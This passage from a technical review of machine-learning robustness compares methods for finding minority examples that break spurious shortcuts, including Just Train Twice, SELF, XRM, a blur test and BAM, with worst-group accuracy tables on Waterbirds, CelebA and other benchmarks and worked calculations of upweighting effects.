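On a majority example the two features have the same sign and partly cancel in the last term. On a minority example they have opposite signs and add up. Suppose the correct label is +1, the real feature is +1, and the shortcut is +1 on the majority example and −1 on the minority example. With made-up weights, the outputs are:

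| Model | α | β | Majority example | Minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More biased | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.4 (wrong) |
| Less biased | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 (right) |
| Difference | | | 0 | 0.6 |

The early model's errors include the minority example only if it is the more biased of the two models, but the difference between them is 0.6 whichever is more biased. The rule fails only if the two models rely on the shortcut equally. It also doesn't use the label, so a mislabelled majority example would not stand out as it would under a rule that selects high-loss examples.

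The theorem compares a majority and a minority example whose features are equally strong, and it assumes that all labels are correct. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the models' probabilities. SELF instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way to compare those probabilities. Switching SELF to total variation distance lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 66.3% on MNLI, so the theorem is only a rough guide to SELF's results.

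The CivilComments result is also weaker evidence about Just Train Twice than it first seemed. A year later, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, traced the collapse in worst-group accuracy to how the SELF experiments balanced the classes. Those experiments sampled toxic comments much more often than their share of the data, so the network saw the same ones repeatedly. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues think it overfit the smaller group within the rarer class. The same happened on CelebA, but balancing the classes by removing examples from the larger one avoided the collapse on both datasets. Liu and colleagues trained their copy with ordinary ERM, so the result does not directly contradict their assumption. But it shows that a change in sampling can determine whether the early or the final model is more biased.

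### How much group balance explains

LaBonte and colleagues also counted how many of the chosen examples came from the worst groups:

| Selection | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Errors of the final model | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Errors of the early-stopped model | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Disagreement, early-stopped and final | 2% | 24% | 4% |
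| Perfect balance | 25% | 25% | 33% |

On CelebA, the final model's errors included the ideal share of blond men, while the examples on which it disagreed with the early-stopped model included almost none. Worst-group accuracy was about the same with either set. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that group balance alone does not explain the results and that the particular examples also matter. They think errors tend to be the hardest or noisiest examples, while disagreements are the ones the network is most uncertain about.

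The paper supports this with the accuracy on the chosen examples after finetuning. On CivilComments, it was about 1% or less for both error rules and 58.1% for disagreement with the early-stopped model, so the last layer could not fit the errors. But it couldn't fit them on MNLI either, where the error rules worked best, so the difficulty of fitting the examples cannot be the whole explanation. The error rules also overshot the ideal balance on CivilComments, which may have hurt their performance.

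The table of group shares also lists accuracies, some of which differ from the main results. On MNLI, it lists 68% for early errors and 71% for disagreement, but early errors score higher in the main table. The paper mentions an error in an earlier version of the code, so the appendix may contain older results. If so, the group shares may also be out of date.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give group balance a larger role. The 2023 SELF paper had reported a "free lunch" in which training on 95% of the training data and retraining the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes in both stages, raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 60.2% to 80.7%. The gain was puzzling because both parts of the data have the same mix of groups.

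Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the two stages, from 0.05 to 1. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had the better ratio. They attribute most of the free lunch to a weak starting point, because repeated sampling had damaged the original CivilComments model and retraining its last layer undid the damage. They say the specific examples may still matter in some cases. Their experiments controlled the group ratio directly and did not compare SELF's four rules at equal balance, which the 2023 paper had left as an open question.

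### XRM: two networks that check each other

Held-out examples also reveal a network's reliance on a shortcut when it has memorised the exceptions in its training data. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with a linear classifier. If the inputs contain nothing that identifies individual examples, the classifier can fit the minority examples only by learning the real feature. If each input also contains enough random detail of its own, the classifier can use that detail to memorise the minority examples and keep using the shortcut. It then gets every training example right, but its predictions on new examples follow the shortcut.

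*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the whole training set. XRM ("cross-risk minimization") trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, so every training example is new to one of them and memorisation cannot hide that network's mistakes on it.

Ordinary networks would still make too few of these mistakes. With a worst-group accuracy of about 60% on Waterbirds, they would get many minority images right even when those images were new to them. XRM therefore makes the two networks more biased by changing training labels as it goes. At each step, the network that does not train on an example predicts its class. If the highest probability it gives to any class is p, XRM replaces the label with that prediction with probability

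$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where K is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1, so a prediction at 0.5 never changes a label, while one at 0.9 changes it 80% of the time if it disagrees with the label.

Suppose network A trains on an image of a waterbird on land, and network B, which does not train on it, gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9. The image's label will probably change to "landbird". Network A then has one more example that pairs a land background with "landbird", and one fewer exception to learn from. Its predictions on B's half of the data become more biased and change more of B's labels. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two minority groups, and the number of changed labels levelled off during training, so there was no need to choose a stopping epoch.

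After training, XRM flags an example if either network's prediction differs from its original label. Each class then has a flagged and an unflagged group, which a method such as group DRO can use in place of true groups. The two networks can split the validation set in the same way, so choosing the learner's settings does not require group labels either.

To choose the settings of the two networks, Pezeshki and colleagues try ten random combinations, discard any that misclassifies an entire class, and keep the one that ends with the most changed labels. On Waterbirds, the combination chosen this way led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, and many quite different settings did nearly as well.

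The rule assumes that confident mistakes on new examples come from a shortcut, but wrong labels cause them too. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, an earlier method, uses a similar pair of networks to find wrong labels. In a dataset with many labelling errors, choosing the settings that change the most labels could therefore favour networks that detect those errors instead of the minority examples.

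### Results and limits of XRM

The table gives the worst-group accuracy (percent) of group DRO with three sources of groups, averaged over ten runs. Without group labels, group DRO treats each class as a group.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human group labels | XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
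| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

Over the first four datasets, XRM's groups averaged 80.4%, about the same as human labels. Just Train Twice averaged 58.9% when tuned without group labels and 76.2% when tuned with them. BAM, another method that amplifies a network's bias, came closest to XRM without group labels, at 79.8%. It beat XRM by seven points on CivilComments, but BAM's figures come from its own paper.

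The human group labels in Colored MNIST could not teach group DRO that colour is misleading, which helps explain the large gain there. They record only which of two training subsets an image came from, and colour predicts the class label well in both (80% and 90% of the time). The result is still encouraging for datasets with wrong class labels, because a quarter of the class labels here contradict the digit's shape. But colour predicts these noisy labels better than shape does, which makes it easier for the two networks to rely on colour.

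XRM's groups also work less well with some other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues trained the learner on equal numbers of examples from each group, discarding the rest, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human labels.

Bayat and colleagues use XRM's predictions without forming groups. They correct the held-out probabilities for how often those predictions are right, then add their logarithm to the learner's output scores during training. This has the same form as a product of experts, with an auxiliary model that has not memorised the examples it makes predictions for. Without group labels, the method reached 73.0% on MNLI, compared with 72.1% for XRM combined with group DRO, but only 68.1% on CivilComments, compared with 72.2%.

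XRM fails when the shortcut is harder to learn than the real feature. Pezeshki and colleagues show this with two tasks whose combined training data look the same. In both, the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images and its colour matches in 85%. When shape is the real feature and colour stops being reliable at test time, ERM scores 37% and XRM with group DRO scores 71%. When colour is the real feature and shape stops being reliable, ERM scores 85% and XRM with group DRO scores 57%. Users can't tell from the training data which task they have, so they need to know whether the easier feature is the misleading one.

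## Perturbing a fully trained model instead of stopping early

XRM holds examples out so that memorisation cannot hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. Kumar instead looks for memorisation in a fully trained network. By then, the loss no longer separates majority from minority images, but Kumar argues that the network fits them differently. A single rule, such as "water means waterbird", covers thousands of majority images. The rule is wrong for minority images, so the network fits each of those using details of that image. Changing a minority image should therefore alter the prediction more often than changing a majority image.

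If this is right, there is no stopping epoch to choose.

### The blur test

The test flags a training image if blurring it changes the trained network's prediction. On Waterbirds, the blur spans 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains from the original pretrained weights, drawing equally from all four sets.

The test takes two predictions per image and needs no threshold. The table shows how many training images it flagged and the test accuracy after retraining, all in per cent:

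| Group | Flagged | ERM | Balanced by the blur test | Balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 7.3 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 70.7 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 69.6 | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 3.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain from true group labels, even though the test's precision was only 36.6%. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 points with true group labels, probably because most of the flagged landbirds actually belonged to the much larger majority group.

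Kumar presents this as a single observation and notes that it used one dataset, one random seed and one blur size, with no matched comparison with methods that use early mistakes. The 23.5-point gain is unlikely to be chance, but the five-point gap between this result and the one with true groups could be. Just Train Twice's published 86.7% is higher than Kumar's network reached even with true groups, so the training setups evidently differ too much to compare the results. The method also replaces the choice of when to stop early with the choice of blur size.

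### Whether blur detects memorisation

Another explanation does not involve memorisation. Blur removes the fine detail that distinguishes one bird from another, but Kumar chose a blur that preserves "coarse structure and color", which may be enough to recognise water or forest. The blurred image would then contain more evidence about the background than about the bird.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for the correct label, with made-up values of 3 from the bird and 2 from the background. On a minority image, the background counts against the label, so its value is −2. Blur leaves 30% of the evidence from the bird and 80% of the evidence from the background:

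| Image | Original total | Blurred total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 | Unchanged |
| Minority | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 | Changed |

The network uses the same rule for both images, yet only the minority image changes class.

Kumar's own accuracies suggest that memorisation is at most part of the story. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a network memorises example i as

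$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i)-P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

If the network fits all its training images and would classify a left-out image as accurately as a test image, a group's average memorisation score is 100% minus its test accuracy. That gives 22% for landbirds on water and 43% for waterbirds on land. Blur changed about 70% of the predictions in both groups, including many for images that the network could probably have classified without memorising them. Waterbirds on land were also no more fragile than landbirds on water, despite having about twice the average memorisation score.

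However, blur probably weakens the background cue without destroying it, because it removes fine detail but keeps colour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments that altered only the backgrounds of Waterbirds images, with at least 500 training runs for each type of change. Networks relied more on the bird when the backgrounds were grey instead of coloured, and also when the backgrounds lost their fine detail. But these experiments altered the images before training, which is different from blurring images for a network that has already learned from sharp ones.

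Removing fine detail probably harms recognition of the bird more than recognition of the background. *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017) links finer distinctions to finer visual detail, and telling kinds of bird apart is presumably a finer distinction than telling water from land. The effect also depends on the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing fine detail had little effect on accuracy under corruption for most datasets, but it had a larger effect for TextileNet and CIFAR-10.

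CelebA would be a good test of the two explanations, because hair colour survives blurring, while the gender shortcut probably depends more on facial detail. The blur test should miss many blond men if it works by removing the real feature, but still flag them if it works by exposing memorisation.

Waterbirds allows a more direct check because it includes pixel-level outlines of the birds, as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes. If minority predictions change because the bird loses detail, blurring only the background should change few of them, though it could still change many if the network had memorised details of the background.

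Kumar mentions preliminary evidence that the test works less well at earlier checkpoints, but we would expect that under both explanations. A network early in training already labels many waterbirds on land as landbirds, so blurring the bird would not change those labels.

Wrong labels are a problem under either explanation. If a network has memorised the label "waterbird" for an ordinary landbird on land, blurring the image will probably change the prediction back to "landbird", and the test will flag the image.

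### Evidence that networks memorise minority examples

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) supports the premise behind the blur test. It proposes that training large networks favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose that, of 1,000 examples, 50 break the shortcut and 100 cannot be classified from the real feature because it is too noisy. A network then has to memorise only 50 examples if it relies on the shortcut, compared with 100 if it relies on the real feature. In the paper's simulations, models used the shortcut and memorised the examples that broke it only when those examples were rare and the shortcut was less noisy than the real feature.

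Delzer and Bender often found that trained networks had perfect accuracy on minority training examples but poor accuracy on new minority examples, as Sagawa and colleagues had found on Waterbirds.

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues traced this to a few channels, the units of a convolutional network. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and ranked its channels by the size of their weights and, separately, by how strongly each group's loss responded to them. Then they set the weights of the top one, two or three channels to zero, replaced them with random values, or added noise to them.

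With the ranking by loss, zeroing these channels changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. Random values had similar effects, while noise usually had smaller ones. On CelebA, zeroing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and by less than 5 points for every other group.

If these channels store memorised examples, disabling them should reduce training accuracy but leave test accuracy alone. The table shows the changes on Waterbirds, in percentage points, with the channels ranked by weight size:

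| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

Waterbirds on land fit the prediction well. The network got 69.6% of them right in training and 57.0% in testing, and zeroing three channels removed most of that gap. For landbirds on water, zeroing three channels changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy.

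Few images are involved, since 10.7 points is about six of the 56 waterbirds on land. The network had classified only 47.8% of its training landbirds on water correctly, so it was far from the converged network that Kumar describes. Many minority images may have been close to the class boundary, where almost any disturbance changes more predictions than it does in groups with 97% accuracy. Disabling randomly chosen channels would help separate the two possibilities.

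You et al. also tried to undo the memorisation by fine-tuning the network so that its internal representations matched those of a copy with the top 0.01% of channels disabled. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over ten runs. More than half of this gain depended on replacing cross-entropy with a squared-error loss during fine-tuning, since accuracy reached only 71.3% with cross-entropy. Stopping the fine-tuning after 10 epochs instead of 20 gave 55.0%, worse than no fine-tuning.

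Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, found stronger evidence on CelebA. For each of 200 training images, they searched for the fewest channels whose removal would change that image's prediction while preserving the predictions on other images. Blond men needed fewer channels than the other groups, perhaps again only because they were closer to the decision boundary. But that does not explain why removing the channels tied to a blond man improved *test* worst-group accuracy in about 75% of cases.

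They then built a network that reserves some channels for memorisation. Every training image uses a shared set of channels plus a few assigned to it at random, and the assigned channels are switched off at test time. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA levelled off at about 80%, compared with about 45% when those channels were left on. This method does not need to identify minority examples.

### Difficulty scores that mostly measure the shortcut

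Memorisation also matters when researchers want to train on less data. They often score each example by difficulty to decide which ones to keep. Feldman's score would require retraining the network without each example in turn, so methods that need less compute use the loss or similar measures. One such measure, EL2N, is how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label early in training.

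Fazla and Hashemi argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that such scores mostly measure the shortcut. In their mathematical model, for a period early in training, every majority example has a loss below log 2 and every minority example has a loss above it. Log 2 is the loss of an even guess between two classes. An unusual bird on a typical background can therefore look easier than a common bird on an unusual background.

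The simplest version of the model assumes that all birds are equally easy to recognise, so it cannot show how much the bird matters. When Fazla and Hashemi let feature strengths vary, the loss on some minority examples fell from the start.

The experimental results are also mixed. Training on the tenth of Waterbirds with the highest EL2N scores gave 88.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth, as expected if high scores mark minority images. But on UrbanCars-B, a version of UrbanCars with only the background shortcut, the highest-scoring tenth gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for a random tenth.

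### Why the early gap closes

The same model describes how the gap between the groups changes. An example's *margin* is the network's output in favour of the correct label, so a negative margin means a mistake. As in the condition for early mistakes, β^c and β^s are the strengths of the real feature and the shortcut, and α is the share of majority examples. Margins start at zero on average and first change at the rates

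$$v_{\text{maj}}=\tfrac12\left[\beta^c+\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right],\qquad v_{\text{min}}=\tfrac12\left[\beta^c-\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\right]$$

The accelerations, which show how these rates begin to change, are approximately

$$A_{\text{maj}}=-\tfrac18(P+Q),\qquad A_{\text{min}}=\tfrac18(Q-P)$$

$$P=(\beta^c)^2+\beta^c\beta^s(2\alpha-1)^2,\qquad Q=(2\alpha-1)\left[\beta^c\beta^s+(\beta^s)^2\right]$$

With 95% majority examples and a shortcut twice as strong as the real feature (β^c = 1, β^s = 2), the values are:

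| Group | Initial rate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.40 | −1.00 |
| Minority | −0.40 | 0.35 |

Majority margins rise quickly but soon slow down. Minority margins fall at first, but their acceleration is positive, so the fall slows and may reverse. Q is larger than P whenever the shortcut is strong enough to be learned first, so the same conditions that create the early gap also start to shrink it.

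The formulas describe only the very start of training, in an extremely wide network with separate parts for the real feature and the shortcut. They cannot predict a stopping epoch for a ResNet-50, but they help explain why one has to be chosen.

### A two-stage score and training on 10% of the data

Fazla and Hashemi score the two features separately. They first train a biased network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, they give every example the weight

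$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{its loss}}{\text{the median loss}}\right)$$

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets 0.007, so the biased network increasingly trains on examples that follow the shortcut. The second network then trains with the biased network's log probabilities added to its own outputs, as in a product of experts. An example's average loss under the biased network is its score for the shortcut, and its average loss under the second network is its score for the real feature.

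To check the scores, Fazla and Hashemi trained other networks on only the birds or only the backgrounds. The shortcut score had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with difficulty on backgrounds and 0.57 with difficulty on birds, so it separates the two, but not completely.

The method then clusters the examples by their losses under the biased network and keeps as many as it can from the high-loss cluster. It fills any remaining places from the other cluster, choosing examples across the whole range of real-feature difficulty if the final set is small. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the results of using true group labels to keep minority examples first, then filling any remaining places with random majority examples.

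| Dataset | ERM, all data | Two-stage score, 10% of data | True groups, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6 | 83.4 | 71.7 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 84.3 | 84.0 |

On Waterbirds, the gain was 10.8 points, although average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Much of the gain probably comes from balance. A tenth of the training set is about 480 images, so a selection that kept all 240 minority images would be half minority. Keeping more data dilutes them, and the advantage shrinks:

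| Share of Waterbirds kept | Minority share if all 240 are kept | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 25% | 90.6% |
| 40% | 13% | 88.6% |
| 60% | 8% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 6% | 83.7% |
| 100% | 5% | 81.2% |

The real-feature score matters more on some datasets than others. When Fazla and Hashemi used true groups to pick the minority examples and this score to pick the rest, accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.1%, no better than with random majority images. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 71.7% with random majority images. Keeping only minority examples can backfire, as it did on MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The dataset has 300 minority examples, but a tenth of the data is only 180 images, so selection by true groups left no majority examples.

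The method uses no group labels for training or validation, though it takes its training settings from earlier studies. It still relies on a short biased run, but shortening that run from a tenth of normal training to a twelfth, or lengthening it to an eighth, changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by less than half a point.

Training on a tenth of the data does not save time here, because the final network trains for ten times as many epochs. Computing the scores adds the equivalent of about 1.1 ordinary training runs. But the selected images can be reused. Those chosen with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds also improved worst-group accuracy by 8 to 16 points in three other architectures.

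## How much the choice of identifier changes the final model

Identifiers differ in which model they use, when they read it and what they look at. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Model that gives the signal | When | Signal | Group-labelled validation set | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Separate biased network | Throughout training | Loss, compared with the learner's | Not in the design, but accuracy drops sharply without one | A second network |
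| Weak language model | Small model, or a copy trained on few examples | After its own training | Predicted probabilities | Not needed to choose the auxiliary | Small |
| Just Train Twice | Copy of the learner | Early | Errors | Needed | A short run, then longer epochs |
| InterpoLL without an auxiliary | The learner | After two epochs | Errors | Unclear | Two epochs at most |
| SPARE | The learner | Usually after one or two epochs | Clusters of outputs | Used to choose the epoch | Almost none |
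| SELF | The learner | Partway and at the end | Disagreement between checkpoints | Needed, but can be very small | Last layer only |
| XRM | Two networks, each trained on half the data | At the end | Errors on the other half | Not needed | About one run per setting tried |
| Blur test | Fully trained network | At the end | Predictions that change under blur | Not needed | One full run |

Most published comparisons between these methods change two things at once, because each method also has its own way of using the examples it flags. Some experiments did keep the repair the same:

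| Comparison | Same repair? | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| InterpoLL on HANS, best and worst of six identifiers | Yes | 0.8 |
| Just Train Twice's upweighting on Waterbirds, with SPARE's clusters or its own error set | Yes | 3.1 |
| Learning from Failure on Dogs & Cats, with or without BiasEnsemble | Yes | 9.8 |
| Group DRO on Waterbirds, with SPARE's or GEORGE's groups | Yes | 11.4 |
| SELF on CivilComments, best and worst of four rules | Yes | 16.4 |
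| Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure on Waterbirds | No | 8.7 |
| SPARE and Just Train Twice on Waterbirds | No | 8.5 |

Even when the repair method stays the same, the effect of the identifier ranges from almost nothing to 16 points. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested many ways of grouping the data with group DRO and with resampling, and found that some groupings gave lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

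### From flags to training weights

With upweighting, it is easy to work out how identification errors affect the training data. Suppose group g has n_g examples, the identifier flags a share r_g of them, and training repeats each flagged example λ times. The group's effective size is then

$$n_g\,\bigl(1+r_g(\lambda-1)\bigr)$$

Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 on Waterbirds. The reconstructed counts for their error set give:

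| Group | Images | Flagged | Effective size | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 69 | 7,015 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73% | 13% |

Waterbirds on water, which the copy flagged by mistake, now make up almost half of the training data. Yet the background has become nearly useless for predicting the label, because guessing from it would be right for 61% of the images, while always answering "waterbird" would be right for 64%.

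The same calculation suggests why "better" error sets did worse:

| Images repeated 100 times | Background points to the right label | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original error set | 61% | 86.7% |
| The error set without waterbirds on water | 29% | 80.7% |
| All true minority images and nothing else | 16% | 75.9% |

In the last two rows, upweighting has gone too far and created a shortcut in the opposite direction. (The last row assumes that λ was also 100, which the paper does not state.) With a perfect identifier, a λ of only 19 would give each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. An unsuitable λ may therefore explain much of the perfect identifier's poor result.

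Kumar instead draws equally from four sets, the flagged and unflagged images of each class, so each set supplies 25% of the draws. The blur test flagged about 385 landbirds, but only 130 of them were on water. Landbirds on water therefore make up about a third of the draws from that set, or about 8.4% of all draws, and the ones the test missed add another 0.4%. The test also flagged 76 waterbirds, of which about 39 were on land.

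| Group | Original share | Share with the blur test | Share with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 13% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 9% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 37% | 25% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 41% | 25% |

Accuracy on landbirds on water may have improved so little because their share little more than doubled, while the share of waterbirds on land grew elevenfold. Missing an image also does more harm here than with Just Train Twice. If the blur test misses a landbird on water, that image gets about a third of its ordinary weight, because it shares a quarter of the draws with more than 3,000 other landbirds.

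### When false alarms do harm

Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision, but the calculations support this only in part. As λ grows, the training data increasingly resemble the flagged set, so the share of minority examples within a class cannot rise much above the identifier's precision in that class. Low precision therefore limits the repair even when every label is correct. In the blur test, precision for landbirds was about 34%.

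Wrongly flagged examples can still be harmless, as in BiasEnsemble, where the learner keeps the images. They can even be useful, as in Just Train Twice, where they helped balance the labels.

Wrong labels do more damage, but a repair method can limit it by learning the example weights instead of fixing them in advance. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns them using a group-labelled dataset, whose class labels must be correct. When up to 40% of the class labels in the data to be weighted were flipped, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero.

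### Why the studies disagree

The repair method explains part of the disagreement. Wrongly flagged examples do little damage when InterpoLL blends them with others, but repeating an image 100 times magnifies the effect of every wrong flag.

The effect of the identifier also depends on how rare minority examples are. BiasEnsemble, for example, helped Learning from Failure much less when they were more common. Class imbalance can also hide differences between identifiers, as on CivilComments, where balancing the labels already produces much of the improvement.

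Tuning may matter most. The clearest evidence comes from BAM ("bias amplification"), a variation on Just Train Twice. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, gave each training example its own adjustable vector b_i and added it to the network's output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)+c\,b_i,\;y_i\bigr)$$

On a hard example, training can lower the loss by adjusting b_i, so the network has less reason to learn the example itself. After T epochs, BAM drops these vectors, collects the network's mistakes and continues training the same network with those examples upweighted. The constant c controls the strength of the effect, and c = 0 is ordinary training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent:

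| c | Best result | T = 80 | T = 100 | T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| 50 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 70 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

At its best, the ordinary identifier was within about two and a half points of the amplified ones, but at 120 epochs it was almost 20 points behind. The choice of identifier could therefore appear to matter little in a study that tunes every identifier with group labels, and a lot in one that uses the same settings for all of them. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the error set, because T and c also change the weights from which the network continues training.

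Li and colleagues tested that continuation separately, using the same error sets either to continue training the network that had made the mistakes or to train a new one. Continuing gave higher worst-group accuracy for every T they tried, from 10 to 120 epochs. This suggests that a network can recover from its own biased start, whereas Just Train Twice trains a new network so that it does not inherit the shortcut.

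Differences between implementations can be just as large. A rerun of Just Train Twice on CivilComments reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 69.3% in the original paper. That gap is wider than many of the gaps between methods.

### Stopping without group labels

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains that ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide because a validation set that resembles the training set contains the same shortcut, so a model that relies on the shortcut scores well. The paper measures the effect with a "price of unawareness", which is above 1 when choosing settings without group labels produces a worse model than choosing them with labels. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.7% when tuned with group labels and 62.5% without, a ratio of 1.39. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024)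 reports that on CelebA, many methods that infer groups did worse than ERM when average accuracy was used to decide when to stop training.

Li, Liu and Hu propose a rule that needs only class labels. It stops training when the classes are closest in validation accuracy. For C classes, the class difference is

$$\mathrm{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}(i)-\mathrm{Acc}(j)\bigr|$$

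They used it to choose the settings as well as the stopping point. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method and selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, group labels | 86.8 | 78.7 | 68.1 | 77.7 |
| Just Train Twice, class difference | 87.1 | 75.4 | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| BAM, group labels | 89.2 | 83.5 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| BAM, class difference | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 |

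The largest loss was 3.4 points, on CelebA, where results with the rule had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. On Waterbirds, BAM did better with this rule than the 86.2% it reached with group labels for only a twentieth of the validation set.

The rule has limited theoretical support. Li and colleagues prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, then the class difference is at most ε. But a small class difference doesn't guarantee that groups have similar accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes each contain 95% majority examples, and a model gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. Both classes have 95% accuracy, so the class difference is zero, even though worst-group accuracy is also zero.

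Kumar's results show a milder version of the problem. Averaging the test accuracies for each group as in the Waterbirds validation set, where both backgrounds are equally common for each type of bird, gives class differences of 13.3 points for ERM, 2.3 for the blur test and 4.4 for true groups. The rule would correctly reject ERM, but it would select the blur-test model over the one trained with true groups, whose worst-group accuracy was five points higher.

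So far the rule has worked better in practice than this might suggest. Li and colleagues also varied the class and group sizes in two artificial datasets, including settings with balanced classes, and found that a smaller class difference went with higher worst-group accuracy in every experiment. But on Waterbirds, the class difference could fluctuate wildly after the first 30 epochs, and they had to discard points where it jumped by more than 10 percentage points.

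Other rules estimate the groups in the validation set:

- EVaLS, from *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), retrains on a balanced mix of high-loss and low-loss examples and chooses its settings on validation subsets in which the shortcut should have different strengths.
- *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) detects attributes in the validation images, measures accuracy on the images with each attribute and averages the results.

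These rules share a weakness with XRM's. If the method overlooks a shortcut in the training data, it may overlook it in the validation data too, and the score will look good.

Many comparisons still avoid the problem by using group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final checkpoint for every method, including those designed to work without group labels. Such results show what a method can achieve with a good stopping rule, which a user without group labels may not have.

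### Which feature is the shortcut?

A deeper objection applies to every method that uses only inputs and class labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that such data cannot reveal which feature is the shortcut unless one makes further assumptions. Their example resembles the two digit tasks on which Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM. Shape and colour agree with the label in these proportions:

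| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
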